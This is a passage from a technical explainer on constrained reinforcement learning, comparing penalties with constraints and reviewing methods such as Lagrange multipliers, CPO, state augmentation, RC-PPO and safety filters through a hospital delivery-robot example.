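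Inactivity can also result from a goal requirement that is too weak. When Pan and colleagues set p to 0 for a simulated hopping robot, it barely moved, because standing still kept its running cost low. With p between 0.1 and 0.7, it often reached the goal at a moderate extra cost. With p between 0.8 and 1, the cost rose sharply but the success rate hardly improved, because random disturbances affected the robot's movements. Requiring an agent to reach the goal therefore prevents inactivity only if the requirement is realistic.

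These replies don't help when no safe policy delivers the sample, as when the detour is closed. Standing still may be the right choice, but it isn't harmless if a patient needs the test result. The hospital could count an undelivered sample as a second cost with a budget of zero, but then no policy would satisfy both budgets. The hospital would have to rank the two harms or decide how many collisions an undelivered sample is worth. If it is worth more than 0.05 collisions, the robot should take the corridor.

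## When a penalty and a constraint give the same behaviour

While the laboratory detour is open, any penalty above 2,000 makes the hospital robot take the same routes as a budget of zero. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large class of tasks works this way. If failure must never happen and a few assumptions hold, some finite penalty makes the best penalised policy both safe and as rewarding as any safe policy can be. A designer can then, in principle, use an ordinary learning algorithm without losing safety or reward. The proof does not extend to budgets above zero, where the robot may exceed the budget even with the right penalty.

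### A penalty large enough to rule out failure

The proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, that rewards are bounded, and that the agent starts in the viability kernel, the set of states from which it can avoid failure forever. It also assumes that once the agent leaves the kernel, it fails within T steps whatever it does. The designer subtracts p points when the agent fails, and the agent discounts this loss like any other reward.

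Outside the kernel, the agent can collect rewards for at most T steps before it loses the p points. The discounted loss is therefore at least pγᵀ, so the value of being outside falls without limit as the designer raises p. Inside the kernel, the agent can follow a safe policy that never incurs the penalty, so its value has a lower bound that does not depend on p. When p is large enough, every step out of the kernel is worth less than every step that stays inside, so no optimal policy leaves. Raising p further changes nothing, because a policy that stays inside never incurs the penalty.

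Solving for the penalty gives the threshold:

p* = [R_out × (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min] ÷ γᵀ

Here R_out is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, R_stay is the lowest reward for a step that starts and ends inside it, and R_leave is the highest reward for any other step. V_min is the best safe policy's lowest value anywhere in the kernel. Every penalty above p* gives the same behaviour as the constraint, although a smaller one may too.

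The division by γᵀ matters most when failure comes late. With γ at 0.9, it multiplies the threshold by about 2.9 if failure can be 10 steps away and by about 194 if it can be 50 steps away. Suppose every reward lies between −1 and 0, as it does for a robot that loses a point per step until it arrives. The terms in the square brackets then add up to at most 1/γ + 1/(1 − γ), which gives these penalties:

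| Discount factor | Failure at once | Failure within 10 steps | Failure within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 32 | 2,156 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 112 | 167 |

A more patient agent needs a much smaller penalty when failure is slow, because it gives more weight to distant losses. It needs a larger penalty when failure is quick, because it also gives more weight to all the points it will lose by staying safe.

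Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses points while driving to the far end, but gains points while falling off the near end, until it hits the ground. With their settings, a penalty of about 4.4 keeps it on the shelf if the fall takes 1 unit of time, but a fall of 5 units requires a penalty of about 295. They therefore advise designers to penalise the earliest state from which failure is certain. For the robot heading towards the fire door, this means penalising the state where it has speed 3 and 2 metres left, one step before the crash.

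The size of the penalty needed also depends on the ordinary reward. For a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, any penalty above zero is enough when the reward is 1 at the target orbit and 0 elsewhere. Rewarding the satellite for being near the right height at any speed put some of the reward outside the kernel, and the penalty had to reach 111. A reward that subtracted points for high speed and for thrust needed a penalty of 136, because the satellite now lost points by staying safe. An agent also loses points by staying safe under the usual goal reward of −1 per step, so that reward will probably need a larger penalty than one given only on arrival.

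### How far the assumptions hold

Without a deadline for failure, an agent could postpone the crash until the discounted penalty was almost nothing. Many smooth models of motion have no such deadline. Massiani and colleagues argue that a deadline is usually realistic even where the model lacks one. They mention a model of landing honeybees in which touchdown takes infinitely long, although real bees do land because they stretch out their legs before they reach the surface. A simulation with finitely many states and actions always has a deadline.

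The assumption that outcomes are certain is harder to accept for a hospital. In the corridor, a low chance of collision raises the penalty needed, much as a long delay does. To keep the robot on the laboratory detour, the penalty must exceed 2,000 when the chance of a collision is 5%, but 200,000 when it is 0.05%. If the robot could always find a slightly less risky shortcut of the same length, no finite penalty would be enough. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to hold under random disturbances as long as the agent can stay safe whatever happens, but they do not prove this. Where no policy can guarantee safety, they expect penalties to do harm.

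They also do not establish whether a finite penalty works for neural networks. Their argument holds only if the values inside and outside the kernel are independent, but training a network to lower its estimate for one state usually changes its estimates for others. A very large penalty can discourage exploration or make the calculations unstable, so the smallest sufficient penalty is preferable, but designers rarely know what it is.

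### Policies that keep some randomness

Many popular algorithms reward a policy for being random as well as for doing the task. The temperature, α, sets the size of the reward for randomness. *Viability of Future Actions* extends the theorem to this case. The best policy then gives every action some probability, including the unsafe ones, so no finite penalty can match a zero budget exactly.

A penalty can still come as close as the designer likes. For any tolerance above zero, there is a penalty beyond which no action that leaves the kernel has a higher probability than that tolerance. The probabilities of the safe actions also approach those of the best safe policy. Suppose the robot has one safe and one unsafe action, and the safe one is worth 5 points more. The chance of the unsafe action is:

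1 ÷ (1 + e^(5/α))

This is 0.7% at a temperature of 1 and 7.6% at a temperature of 2. The gap between the two actions has to grow to 10 points to bring it back to 0.7%, so a designer who raises the temperature must raise the penalty too.

Even 0.7% is a high risk for a robot that makes the choice thousands of times. However, engineers often deploy only the policy's mode, which always takes the most likely action. The paper proves that the mode is completely safe once the penalty passes a finite threshold.

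Rewarding a policy for acting randomly during training can also keep it a useful distance from the edge of the kernel, where few actions are safe. In a simulated pendulum with a reward for leaning, policies trained at higher temperatures stood more upright and withstood stronger disturbances. A simulated hopping robot also became more robust, but at high temperatures it sometimes learned to stand still.

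### When the budget is above zero

A zero budget rules out every action that leaves the kernel. The remaining problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has an optimal deterministic policy. A large enough penalty has the same effect because it makes those actions worse than the alternatives. With a budget above zero, the agent may take unsafe actions some of the time, and the best policy may have to choose between actions at random.

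Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions, a discount factor of 0.1 and a budget of 0.01. One action is safe and earns nothing. The other earns a reward but leads to failure. If θ is the probability of the unsafe action, they write the problem as:

maximise 0.1θ subject to 0.1θ ≤ 0.01

The answer is θ = 0.1. The penalty arrives one step after the reward, so it carries an extra factor of 0.1, and the penalised score is:

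0.1θ × (1 − 0.1p)

For p below 10, the best choice is θ = 1, and the agent always fails. For p above 10, the best choice is θ = 0, and the agent leaves the allowance unused. At exactly 10, every θ scores zero, so the right answer ties with constant failure. The penalised score does not include the budget, so the penalty would still be 10 with a budget of 0.05, even though the right answer would then be θ = 0.5.

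The hospital robot behaves in the same way under its budget of 0.02 collisions per pharmacy trip. If it uses the corridor on a share q of trips, its score is:

−20 + q × (10 − 0.05p)

The best admissible policy has q = 0.4. With a penalty of 199, the agent always takes the corridor (q = 1) and breaks the budget. Raising the penalty to 201 makes it take the detour every time (q = 0). At 200, the corridor, the detour and every mixture of them score −20, so an algorithm that maximises this score perfectly could settle on any of these policies, depending on where it started or on noise in the data.

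A penalty can sometimes produce the same behaviour as a budget above zero. Suppose the hospital opens a side passage to the pharmacy that takes 14 steps and has a 2% chance of one collision. This route meets the budget exactly, and it is the single best route for any penalty between about 133 and 300. A penalty can therefore select a policy that uses the whole budget if that policy is clearly better than any mixture of the alternatives. If the hospital changes the budget to 3%, the best policy is again a mixture, now of the side passage and the corridor, and no penalty makes that mixture the only best policy.

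### What zero duality gap means

A well-known theorem seems to contradict this. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that solving the best penalised problem gives the same score as solving the constrained one. Their penalised score includes a credit for any unused budget:

return + λ × (budget − expected collisions)

For each weight λ, take the policy with the highest such score. That score can never be lower than the best admissible return, because an admissible policy never gets a negative credit. The weight that makes it as low as possible therefore gives the tightest estimate, and the duality gap is whatever difference remains. For pharmacy trips with only the corridor and the detour, and a budget of 0.02:

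| Weight λ | Corridor | Detour | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −20 | −10 |
| 100 | −13 | −18 | −13 |
| 200 | −16 | −16 | −16 |
| 300 | −19 | −14 | −14 |

The lowest figure in the last column is −16, which is also the return of the policy that takes the corridor on 40% of trips, so the gap is zero, as the theorem predicts. But at a weight of 200, always taking the corridor also scores −16, although it causes two and a half times as many collisions as the hospital allows. The theorem shows only that the two scores are equal, so a policy with the best penalised score may still be inadmissible.

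The proof uses how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less. The return and the expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any weighted average of two policies' frequencies, there is a third policy with those frequencies, and its return and cost are the same weighted average of theirs. If the robot can earn −20 with no collisions and −10 with 0.05, it can reach every point on the line between them. The best return therefore rises with the budget along a straight line or a curve with diminishing gains, and this shape makes the gap vanish. The slope of the robot's line is 200 points per collision, the same as the critical penalty.

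Paternain and colleagues also require that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. No policy can do this when the budget is zero, since costs are never negative, so their proof does not cover the case that Massiani and colleagues treat. The result can also fail when the designer knows a transition probability only to within a range and wants a policy that is robust across the whole range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the gap is above zero but closes when the range shrinks to a single value.

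### A problem that no weight can solve

The tie at a penalty of 200 at least includes the right policy. In the counterexample of Ramirez and colleagues, which comes from optimisation in general and involves no agent, the right answer is never among the best penalised ones. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so as to:

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.8

(The paper allows any limit between 0 and 1.) The cosine falls as x grows and the sine rises, so the answer is the largest x that the limit permits. There, the sine is 0.8 and the cosine is 0.6. With a penalty weight c, the task becomes:

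minimise cos x + c sin x

The second derivative is −cos x − c sin x, which is negative between the two ends. The curve is therefore concave, and its minimum must be at one end. The penalised score is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the cosine is 1 instead of 0.6. If c is 1, the two ends tie, and neither is the constrained optimum.

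In optimisation theory, the weight that corresponds to the right answer is the Lagrange multiplier, which here is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. At that weight, the slope of the penalised score is zero at the right answer, as the theory requires. But the score is also at its maximum there, 1.67, so the right answer is the worst choice in the whole range.

The hospital can run into the same problem if it insists on one fixed route. Suppose the side passage takes 17 steps instead of 14, still with a 2% chance of a collision, and is now the fastest single route within the budget. The corridor scores highest when the penalty is below 200, and the detour scores highest when it is above 200. At exactly 200, the side passage scores −21 and the other two routes score −20, so no penalty makes the side passage the best choice.

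Random mixing removes the problem by allowing solutions that choose between options at random. A robot that takes the corridor on 40% of trips averages 16 steps at the same collision rate, which is better than always taking the side passage. In the cosine example, choosing π/2 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise gives an average sine of 0.8 and an average cosine of 0.2, well below 0.6. The best solution is now a mixture of the two ends, and a weight of 1 gives it the same penalised score as either end. The counterexample is therefore weaker evidence against penalties in a CMDP than in machine learning generally. It applies in full only if the hospital rejects mixing, for example because the limit has to hold on every trip.

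### Why mixing policies differs from mixing networks

Neural networks do not have this convenient shape. If one network steers left around a pillar and another steers right, averaging their parameters could easily produce a network that drives straight into it. A designer could keep both networks and toss a coin to choose between them before each trip, but ordinary training adjusts one set of parameters at a time and does not search over such random mixtures.

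Paternain and colleagues show that the gap remains small if the network can approximate every policy closely. If it can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, summed over actions, it can match that policy's visiting frequencies to within ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.001 can therefore grow to 0.1. Even a tiny gap doesn't guarantee that training will find the right parameters, because the problem is still non-convex in them.

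Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, criticise guarantees that hold only for the average over training. Such an average can hide violations, because cautious early policies can cancel out dangerous later ones. This matters because the designer has to deploy a single policy. Their method subtracts a penalty based on the square of how far the policy exceeds its limit. They prove that, under their assumptions, the final policy is nearly optimal and nearly within the limit.

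A penalty that applies only above the collision budget avoids the tie. Suppose the budget is an average of 0.02 collisions per trip, and the robot loses points only on the excess, at a rate of 300 per collision. Using the corridor more often raises its score until it reaches the budget and lowers it after that, so the only best policy takes the corridor on exactly 40% of trips. Squaring the excess makes the score smoother but permits a small violation. With a weight of 100,000 on the square, the robot averages 0.021 collisions per trip.

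Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a squared penalty on any excess over the limit to a method that also uses a Lagrange multiplier. The penalty is zero whenever the policy is within the limit, and they prove that adding it leaves the solutions of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions unchanged. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on the excess from their criticism. This makes sense, because the formula for such a penalty includes the limit. The penalty also depends on the policy's average over many trips, so the designer cannot write it as a fixed number of points per collision.

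### Tasks that no weighted reward induces

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a harmless task that no fixed weighting can solve. In a hospital version of the task, a robot must spend at least a third of its time on each of two wards and as much of the rest as possible at its dock. At each step on a ward, it can stay or return to the dock. At the dock, it must leave for one of the wards. If it chooses between its two options with equal probability each time, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is the best it can do.

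Suppose the robot instead earns 1 point per step at the dock and a fixed number of points per step on each ward. If one ward is worth more than the other, the best policy never visits the less valuable one. If both are worth the same amount below 1, the best policy returns to the dock after every visit. The robot then spends half its time there, which leaves too little for at least one ward. If both are worth the same amount above 1, the best policy stays on one ward for ever. If both are worth exactly 1, every policy earns the same, including one that never leaves the first ward.

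Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that a designer cannot stop adjusting the weights at some point and keep the current policy, because each policy neglects some requirement. They therefore make the weights part of the state and keep updating them after training. When the robot neglects a ward, the weight on that ward rises until the robot goes there. Under their assumptions, the robot's behaviour over time meets every requirement with probability one and comes close to the best possible reward.

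Adding information to the state can also let a reward express a limit on each trip. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues, in which the state includes how much of the limit remains and the reward becomes minus infinity once the agent exceeds the limit. The 2026 paper's own method tracks similar information but uses a bounded reward, which its proofs require.

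### What this means for the reward hypothesis

These examples are relevant to the reward hypothesis, the claim that a single reward can express any goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks and environments, no reward that depends only on the current situation can express the task. It also gives efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) identifies the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, rather than confirming or refuting it. These conditions include the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty.

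Budgets conflict with two of these axioms. One, independence, implies that a random choice between two options cannot be better than both. But under the 2% budget, the 40% mixture is better than the detour because it is faster, and better than the corridor because the corridor exceeds the budget. A reward cannot reproduce that ranking, since the expected score of a mixture always lies between the scores of its parts.

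A zero budget conflicts with continuity because it allows no risk of a collision. If a fast safe trip is better than a slow safe trip, and both are better than a collision, continuity requires that some small enough risk of a collision is worth taking for the faster trip. The theorem of Massiani and colleagues is compatible with this because it covers only cases where each action either leads to failure within a fixed time or does not, which excludes very small risks. In those cases, a penalty can produce the same behaviour as a zero budget without expressing the principle that no risk is acceptable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches the related conclusion that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must rule out goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale.

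A defender of the hypothesis could answer that the hospital's real purpose is fast deliveries and few injuries, not the 2% budget. If a collision is as bad as 200 steps of delay, the hospital has no reason to prefer one mixture of routes to another, and the tie describes its interests correctly. This reply works if the budget stands in for a trade-off between collisions and delay, but it fails if the hospital has promised its staff a maximum collision rate, because a robot that always takes the corridor breaks that promise however many steps it saves.

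## How constraints are built into training and action

If a hospital promises its staff at most 0.02 collisions per pharmacy trip, engineers have four main ways to make the robot meet that limit. They can adjust a weight on collisions during training, restrict each update to the policy, include the remaining collision budget in the state, or check every action before the robot carries it out. Only checking actions can protect people before the robot has learned anything, but it requires the most knowledge of how the robot moves.

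### Adjusting a Lagrange multiplier

Training with a Lagrange multiplier alternates between two steps. The algorithm improves the policy as if the current weight λ were a fixed penalty. Then it measures the average cost of the new policy and changes the weight:

new λ = max{0, λ + step size × (average cost − budget)}

Suppose the step size is 1,000, each round includes enough pharmacy trips to measure the cost accurately, and the robot always finds the best route for the current weight. A round in the corridor raises the weight by 1,000 × (0.05 − 0.02), or 30. A round on the detour lowers it by 1,000 × 0.02, or 20. The corridor is the better route while the weight is below 200, and the detour is better above that. If the weight starts at zero and the robot takes the corridor when the routes tie, training goes like this:

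| Round | Weight at the start | Route | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0, 30, 60, … 180 | Corridor | +30 each round |
| 8 | 210 | Detour | −20 |
| 9 | 190 | Corridor | +30 |
| 10 | 220 | Detour | −20 |
| 11 | 200 | Corridor | +30 |
| 12 | 230 | Detour | −20 |

Round 13 starts at 210 again, so rounds 8 to 12 repeat for as long as training continues. The robot takes the corridor in two rounds out of five, averaging 0.02 collisions and 16 steps per trip. These averages match those of the best admissible policy, but the robot doesn't follow that policy in any single round. It exceeds the budget in some rounds and uses none of it in the others.

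The guarantee is therefore about the average over rounds. Each update adds the step size times that round's excess cost, so adding up the updates gives:

average excess over K rounds ≤ λ after K rounds ÷ (step size × K)

After 100 rounds the weight is at most 230, so the average cost is at most 0.0023 above the budget. The argument fails if the weight grows without limit, as it does when no policy can meet the budget. The argument also doesn't help a designer who has to deploy one policy. If training stops after round 11, the robot always uses the corridor; if it stops after round 12, the robot never does. To get the mixture, the designer can store the policies from the last five rounds and pick one at random before each trip, or keep updating the weight after training, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do.

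A neural network changes its behaviour gradually, which makes the swings larger. Suppose the robot stays on its old route for 10 more rounds after the weight crosses 200 in either direction. It then spends 17 rounds in a row in the corridor while the weight climbs from 0 to 510, and 26 rounds on the detour while the weight falls back to 0. The robot still spends about 40% of rounds in the corridor, but each violation lasts much longer.

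Achiam and colleagues observed this problem with a simulated four-legged robot that earned points for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. The robot roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and the cost began rising faster than the multiplier could. Starting with a high weight does not reliably fix this. For a simpler robot, a starting weight of 1,000 prevented violations but could reduce the return substantially. In the hospital example, the same starting weight would keep the robot on the detour for 40 rounds before it tried the corridor.

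### Damping the multiplier with PID control

PID control is a standard engineering method for holding a quantity at a target, such as the speed of a car on cruise control. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, after the three terms that it adds together. Applied to a multiplier, it gives:

λ = max{0, K_P × current excess + K_I × sum of all excesses so far + K_D × latest rise in cost}

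The middle term on its own is essentially the ordinary update, with K_I as the step size. The proportional term responds immediately to a violation and disappears when the violation ends. With K_I at 1,000 and K_P at 2,000, a round in the corridor adds an extra 60 to the weight at once. For the robot that reacts 10 rounds late, this shortens each run of corridor rounds from 17 rounds to 14. With K_P at 5,000, the runs shorten to 11 rounds. They can't get shorter, because the algorithm needs one round to measure the violation and the robot needs 10 to react.

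The derivative term responds to a cost that is rising but still within the budget. If the average goes from 0.010 to 0.015 collisions per trip, a K_D of 10,000 adds 50 to the weight before the robot has broken any limit.

Belouadah and colleagues say CPPO-PID, a 2020 method of this kind, reduces oscillations. But it doesn't guarantee that any particular round meets the budget, and the designer must choose three numbers instead of one. In Belouadah and colleagues' own tests, CPPO-PID did well on several running tasks but earned 6.4 points on a navigation task where their method earned 23.8.

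### Restricting each policy update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the 2017 algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep every policy within the budget while it learns. Each update has four steps:

1. The robot makes a batch of trips with its current policy.
2. From these trips, the algorithm estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the return and the cost.
3. It chooses the change with the highest estimated return, considering only changes that keep the estimated cost within the budget and the new policy close to the old one.
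4. It checks the result against the batch and shrinks the change until the estimates pass.

If no small change would bring the policy within the budget, the algorithm ignores the return and reduces the cost as fast as it can. The new policy has to stay close to the old one because all the estimates come from the old policy's trips. CPO therefore keeps the average KL divergence between them, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, below a small number δ. It also uses a multiplier to solve the third step, but it calculates a new one for every update, so the multiplier can't lag behind the policy.

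The policy for pharmacy trips could have a single parameter, the share of trips through the corridor. If the robot always takes the detour at first, each update raises this share a little. Once it reaches 40%, the estimated cost equals the budget and the share stops rising. If the estimates are accurate, training ends with one policy that uses the whole budget, a result the multiplier alone did not produce.

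Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far an update can exceed the budget:

expected cost after the update ≤ budget + √(2δ) × γε ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost in any state. The limit is very loose. With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and ε at only 0.001 collisions, the second term is 1.4 collisions per trip, or 70 times the hospital's budget. Reducing that term to 0.01 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, so the policy would hardly change between updates.

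In practice CPO did much better than this bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that ran in circles or collected apples while avoiding bombs, and in the simpler tasks the cost settled almost exactly at its limit. In most tasks they also built in a safety margin by adding to each step's cost a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. This made up for nearly all of the approximation errors.

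On the four-legged robot's circle task, a fixed penalty with a weight of 1 led to huge constraint violations, while a weight of 5 produced a robot that never learned to earn any reward. CPO found a suitable weight by itself.

### What newer methods change near the limit

CPO treats all policies within the budget alike, so it can choose one right at the limit, where a small error in the estimates leads to a violation. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 handle policies at the limit differently.

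C-TRPO, from 2025, changes the measure of closeness between policies. Belouadah and colleagues describe a barrier term that keeps unsafe policies out of the region of permitted updates. In their tests, C-TRPO's average cost still ended above the limit on three of nine tasks, perhaps because any such algorithm has to estimate costs from samples.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy a bonus for staying below the limit. Their method, IP3O, subtracts the following amount from the return, where x is the expected cost minus the budget:

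ηx, if x is zero or more
ηα(e^(x/α) − 1), if x is below zero

Above the budget, this is a penalty on the excess with weight η. Below the budget, the excess is negative, so the policy earns a bonus, which levels off at ηα. Hazra and colleagues explain why it levels off using the example of a robot that has to get past a pond. A small bonus keeps the robot away from the edge, but a bonus that kept growing would send it so far around the pond that it never reached its goal.

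A theorem in the IP3O paper states that IP3O has the same solution as the constrained problem if η is at least as large as the best multiplier. The hospital example contradicts this. The best multiplier for pharmacy trips is 200, but with α at 0.01, the highest-scoring policy takes the corridor on only 32% of trips when η is 300 and 18% when η is 600, instead of 40%. The bonus is still growing at the limit, so a larger weight makes the robot slower than it needs to be.

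In simulation, IP3O had the fewest violations overall in two of three groups of tasks. In the third group, Hazra and colleagues set α to 0.1, which makes the bonus small, and the policy often exceeded its limit but earned much more reward. So the designer still has to choose how strongly to favour safety.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, start the penalty before the policy reaches the limit. (Their abbreviation, PCPO, also belongs to an unrelated method from 2020.) The penalty per unit of cost is:

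1 ÷ (τ × unused budget), up to a maximum of τ

Halving the unused budget therefore doubles the penalty rate, until the rate reaches its maximum, τ. For pharmacy trips, τ has to be above 200. The robot would always use the corridor if τ were 100, but would stop just short of the budget if τ were 300. The designer can set τ without knowing the exact multiplier, as long as τ is larger.

When the policy is near its cost limit, PCPO also gives a bonus for exploring actions that strongly affect the cost. The bonus depends on the size of the effect but not its direction, so an action that sharply raises the cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it just as sharply. Yang and colleagues nevertheless say that the bonus doesn't reward unsafe behaviour. The penalty apparently outweighs it in practice. On four simulated running tasks, PCPO's average cost stayed within the limit, and its average return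 was 8% to 28% higher than the next best compliant method's.

CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, adjusts the squared penalty on the excess according to how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy's parameters. Suppose a policy is 0.03 over its budget. If changing a parameter by 1 changes the cost by 0.1, the parameter must change by 0.3 to reach the limit. If the same change alters the cost by 1, the parameter must change by only 0.03, and a correction sized for the first case would be 10 times too large. CSPO measures this slope before each update and scales the correction, aiming to remove a set fraction of the excess. Belouadah and colleagues set this fraction to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for running, where violations tend to be sudden.

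CSPO had the highest return among compliant methods on all four navigation tasks. But on a running task with a simulated half-cheetah, it earned about 2,010 points, while an older method earned 2,870 within the same limit. Belouadah and colleagues also warn that the slope is hard to estimate when costs are rare.

That warning matters for the hospital and applies to every method that learns from measured costs. A robot that averages exactly its budget of 0.02 collisions per trip will have none in about 13% of 100-trip batches. Such a batch contains no evidence that the corridor is dangerous, so the algorithm may send the robot there more often. Larger batches reduce the problem but allow more collisions between updates.

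### Putting the remaining budget into the state

All these training methods limit the average cost across trips. Limiting the cost of every trip requires state augmentation, which adds the cost so far, or the remaining budget, to the state.

Suppose an errand goes to the laboratory and then to the pharmacy, each stage has the usual routes, and the hospital accepts one light bump per errand but never two. A robot that doesn't keep count can only comply by taking a detour on one stage every time. The cheapest plan is the laboratory corridor followed by the pharmacy detour, which takes 30 steps. A robot that keeps count can use the laboratory corridor and then take the pharmacy detour only if it has already had a bump. On average this takes:

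10 + 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 20.5 steps

It still never has a second bump.

The count also lets the designer penalise only trips that exceed the allowance. Jiang, Mai and colleagues do this in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*. They subtract nothing from the reward while a trip is within its allowance. When the total cost first exceeds the allowance, they subtract λ times the whole total, and after that λ times each further cost. An ordinary multiplier penalises every trip in proportion to its cost, including trips that stay within the allowance.

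Their example has three routes and an allowance of 4. Two of the routes earn 8 points at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 points at a cost of 3. An ordinary multiplier makes the third route the best choice only when λ is above 2.5:

3 − 3λ > 8 − 5λ

If only excessive trips lose points, the condition is 3 > 8 − 5λ, so λ only has to be above 1. To keep some exploration, Jiang and colleagues require the agent to choose each route at least 10% of the time. With a large enough λ, both methods then earn 4 points on average at a cost of 3.4. (The paper gives 3.8, which doesn't match its own route costs.)

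A smaller weight is useful, but neither method uses the full average budget of 4. An agent would meet that budget exactly and earn 5.5 points if, half the time, it took the routes that use more of the budget. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough λ always produces a policy that meets the average budget, but it may be much more cautious than necessary.

State augmentation doesn't prevent violations during learning, because the agent has to exceed its budget to find out what happens. It also makes the task larger, because the agent has to learn what to do in every position with every possible amount of budget left, and it may rarely experience some of these combinations.

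### RC-PPO and the search for the smallest bound

RC-PPO, the algorithm of So and colleagues, uses state augmentation to reach a goal safely with as little energy as possible. It adds two quantities to the ordinary state x:

- **A safety flag, y.** It starts at −1 and changes to +1 if the agent ever enters an unsafe state. It never changes back.
- **A cost bound, z.** It starts at a chosen value z₀, and each step subtracts the energy used.

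So and colleagues then define a new goal function in terms of g, the function that is zero or less in the goal set:

ĝ = max{g(x), C × y, −z}

The constant C is positive, so ĝ is zero or less only if the agent is at the goal, has never been unsafe and has used no more than z₀ units of energy. This simplifies the reach-avoid problem to reaching a goal in the larger state. The problem's value is the lowest ĝ on the trip. Without the flag, a collision on the way to the goal would not affect this minimum.

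The minimum energy needed is the smallest z₀ for which the value is zero or less. On the pharmacy detour, the hospital robot uses 60 units at full speed and 40 at half speed, so the value is positive when z₀ is 30 and zero or less when z₀ is 40.

RC-PPO learns in two phases. In the first, it trains a policy and a value function that both take z as an input. Each training trip starts with z set to a random bound from a range the designer chose, so one network learns to act on both tight and generous energy allowances. The training uses a modified version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that keeps each policy update small. As in the work of Hsu and colleagues, a discount factor makes the value easier to learn.

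The policy has to be random during this phase so that training can improve it. This makes the value an average over possible trips, and a negative average doesn't guarantee that every trip succeeds. In phase two, So and colleagues therefore keep only the policy's most likely action in each state and retrain the value function for this fixed policy. They then search for the smallest bound with a value of zero or less by repeatedly halving the range. For the pharmacy trip, a search between 0 and 100 would try 50, 25, 37.5 and 43.75, and close in on 40. The robot can repeat this search at every state, or a second network can learn the answers in advance.

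So and colleagues tested RC-PPO on six simulated tasks, including a pendulum, a drone in wind and a fixed-wing aircraft. They counted a run as successful only if the agent reached the goal without violating a constraint. When the other algorithms received a reward only at the goal, RC-PPO had the highest success rate on every task. The other algorithms did much better with a shaped reward for getting closer to the goal. RC-PPO's success rate was then comparable to the best of them, and its cumulative cost was up to 57% lower.

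The trained behaviour helps to explain the saving. RC-PPO swung the pendulum back and forth to build up energy instead of forcing it upright, which took longer but needed less effort. It flew the drone downwind at first, and the drone reached its goal sooner and with less energy. A designer might not have found a single trade-off between speed and energy that produced both strategies.

The 57% figure is the largest saving, not a typical one. The proof that the smallest bound gives the best policy also assumes an exact value function. If the network wrongly gives a bound of 35 a negative value, the robot sets off with too small an allowance and may never arrive. Although the theory covers only deterministic outcomes, So and colleagues also tested the trained policies with random disturbances to the controls. RC-PPO still had the lowest cumulative cost, with success rates similar to other methods'.

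### Checking every action

A safety filter doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. The policy proposes an action, the filter uses a model to predict the resulting state, and the robot carries out the action only if that state is safe, meaning inside the viability kernel. Otherwise the filter substitutes a safe action, usually the one closest to the proposal.

A shield is a filter that engineers compute in advance, usually from a model with a limited number of states. It lists the permitted actions for each state. For the robot heading towards the fire door, the table of speeds and distances in the viability kernel contains all the information a shield needs. For example, if the robot tried to speed up from 2 to 3 with 5 metres left, it would end up at speed 3 with 2 metres left. That state is outside the kernel, so the shield would keep the robot at speed 2.

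A control barrier function replaces the list with a formula for the safety margin. The margin, b, is zero or more in safe states and negative elsewhere. The filter permits an action only if the margin doesn't shrink too quickly:

b after the action ≥ (1 − κ) × b before the action

The designer chooses κ between 0 and 1. If the margin starts at zero or more, it can never become negative, so the robot stays safe for ever. For the fire door, we can define the margin as the distance left minus the distance that the kernel requires at the current speed. At speed 2 with 6 metres left, the margin is 5, and the filter treats the possible speeds as follows:

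| Proposed speed | Distance left | Margin | κ = 1 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 m | 0 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | 4 m | 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 1 | 5 m | 5 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

With κ at 1, the filter acts just like the shield and intervenes only at the last moment. Smaller values make the robot slow down earlier. Braking never reduces the margin in this example, so the filter always has a safe action.

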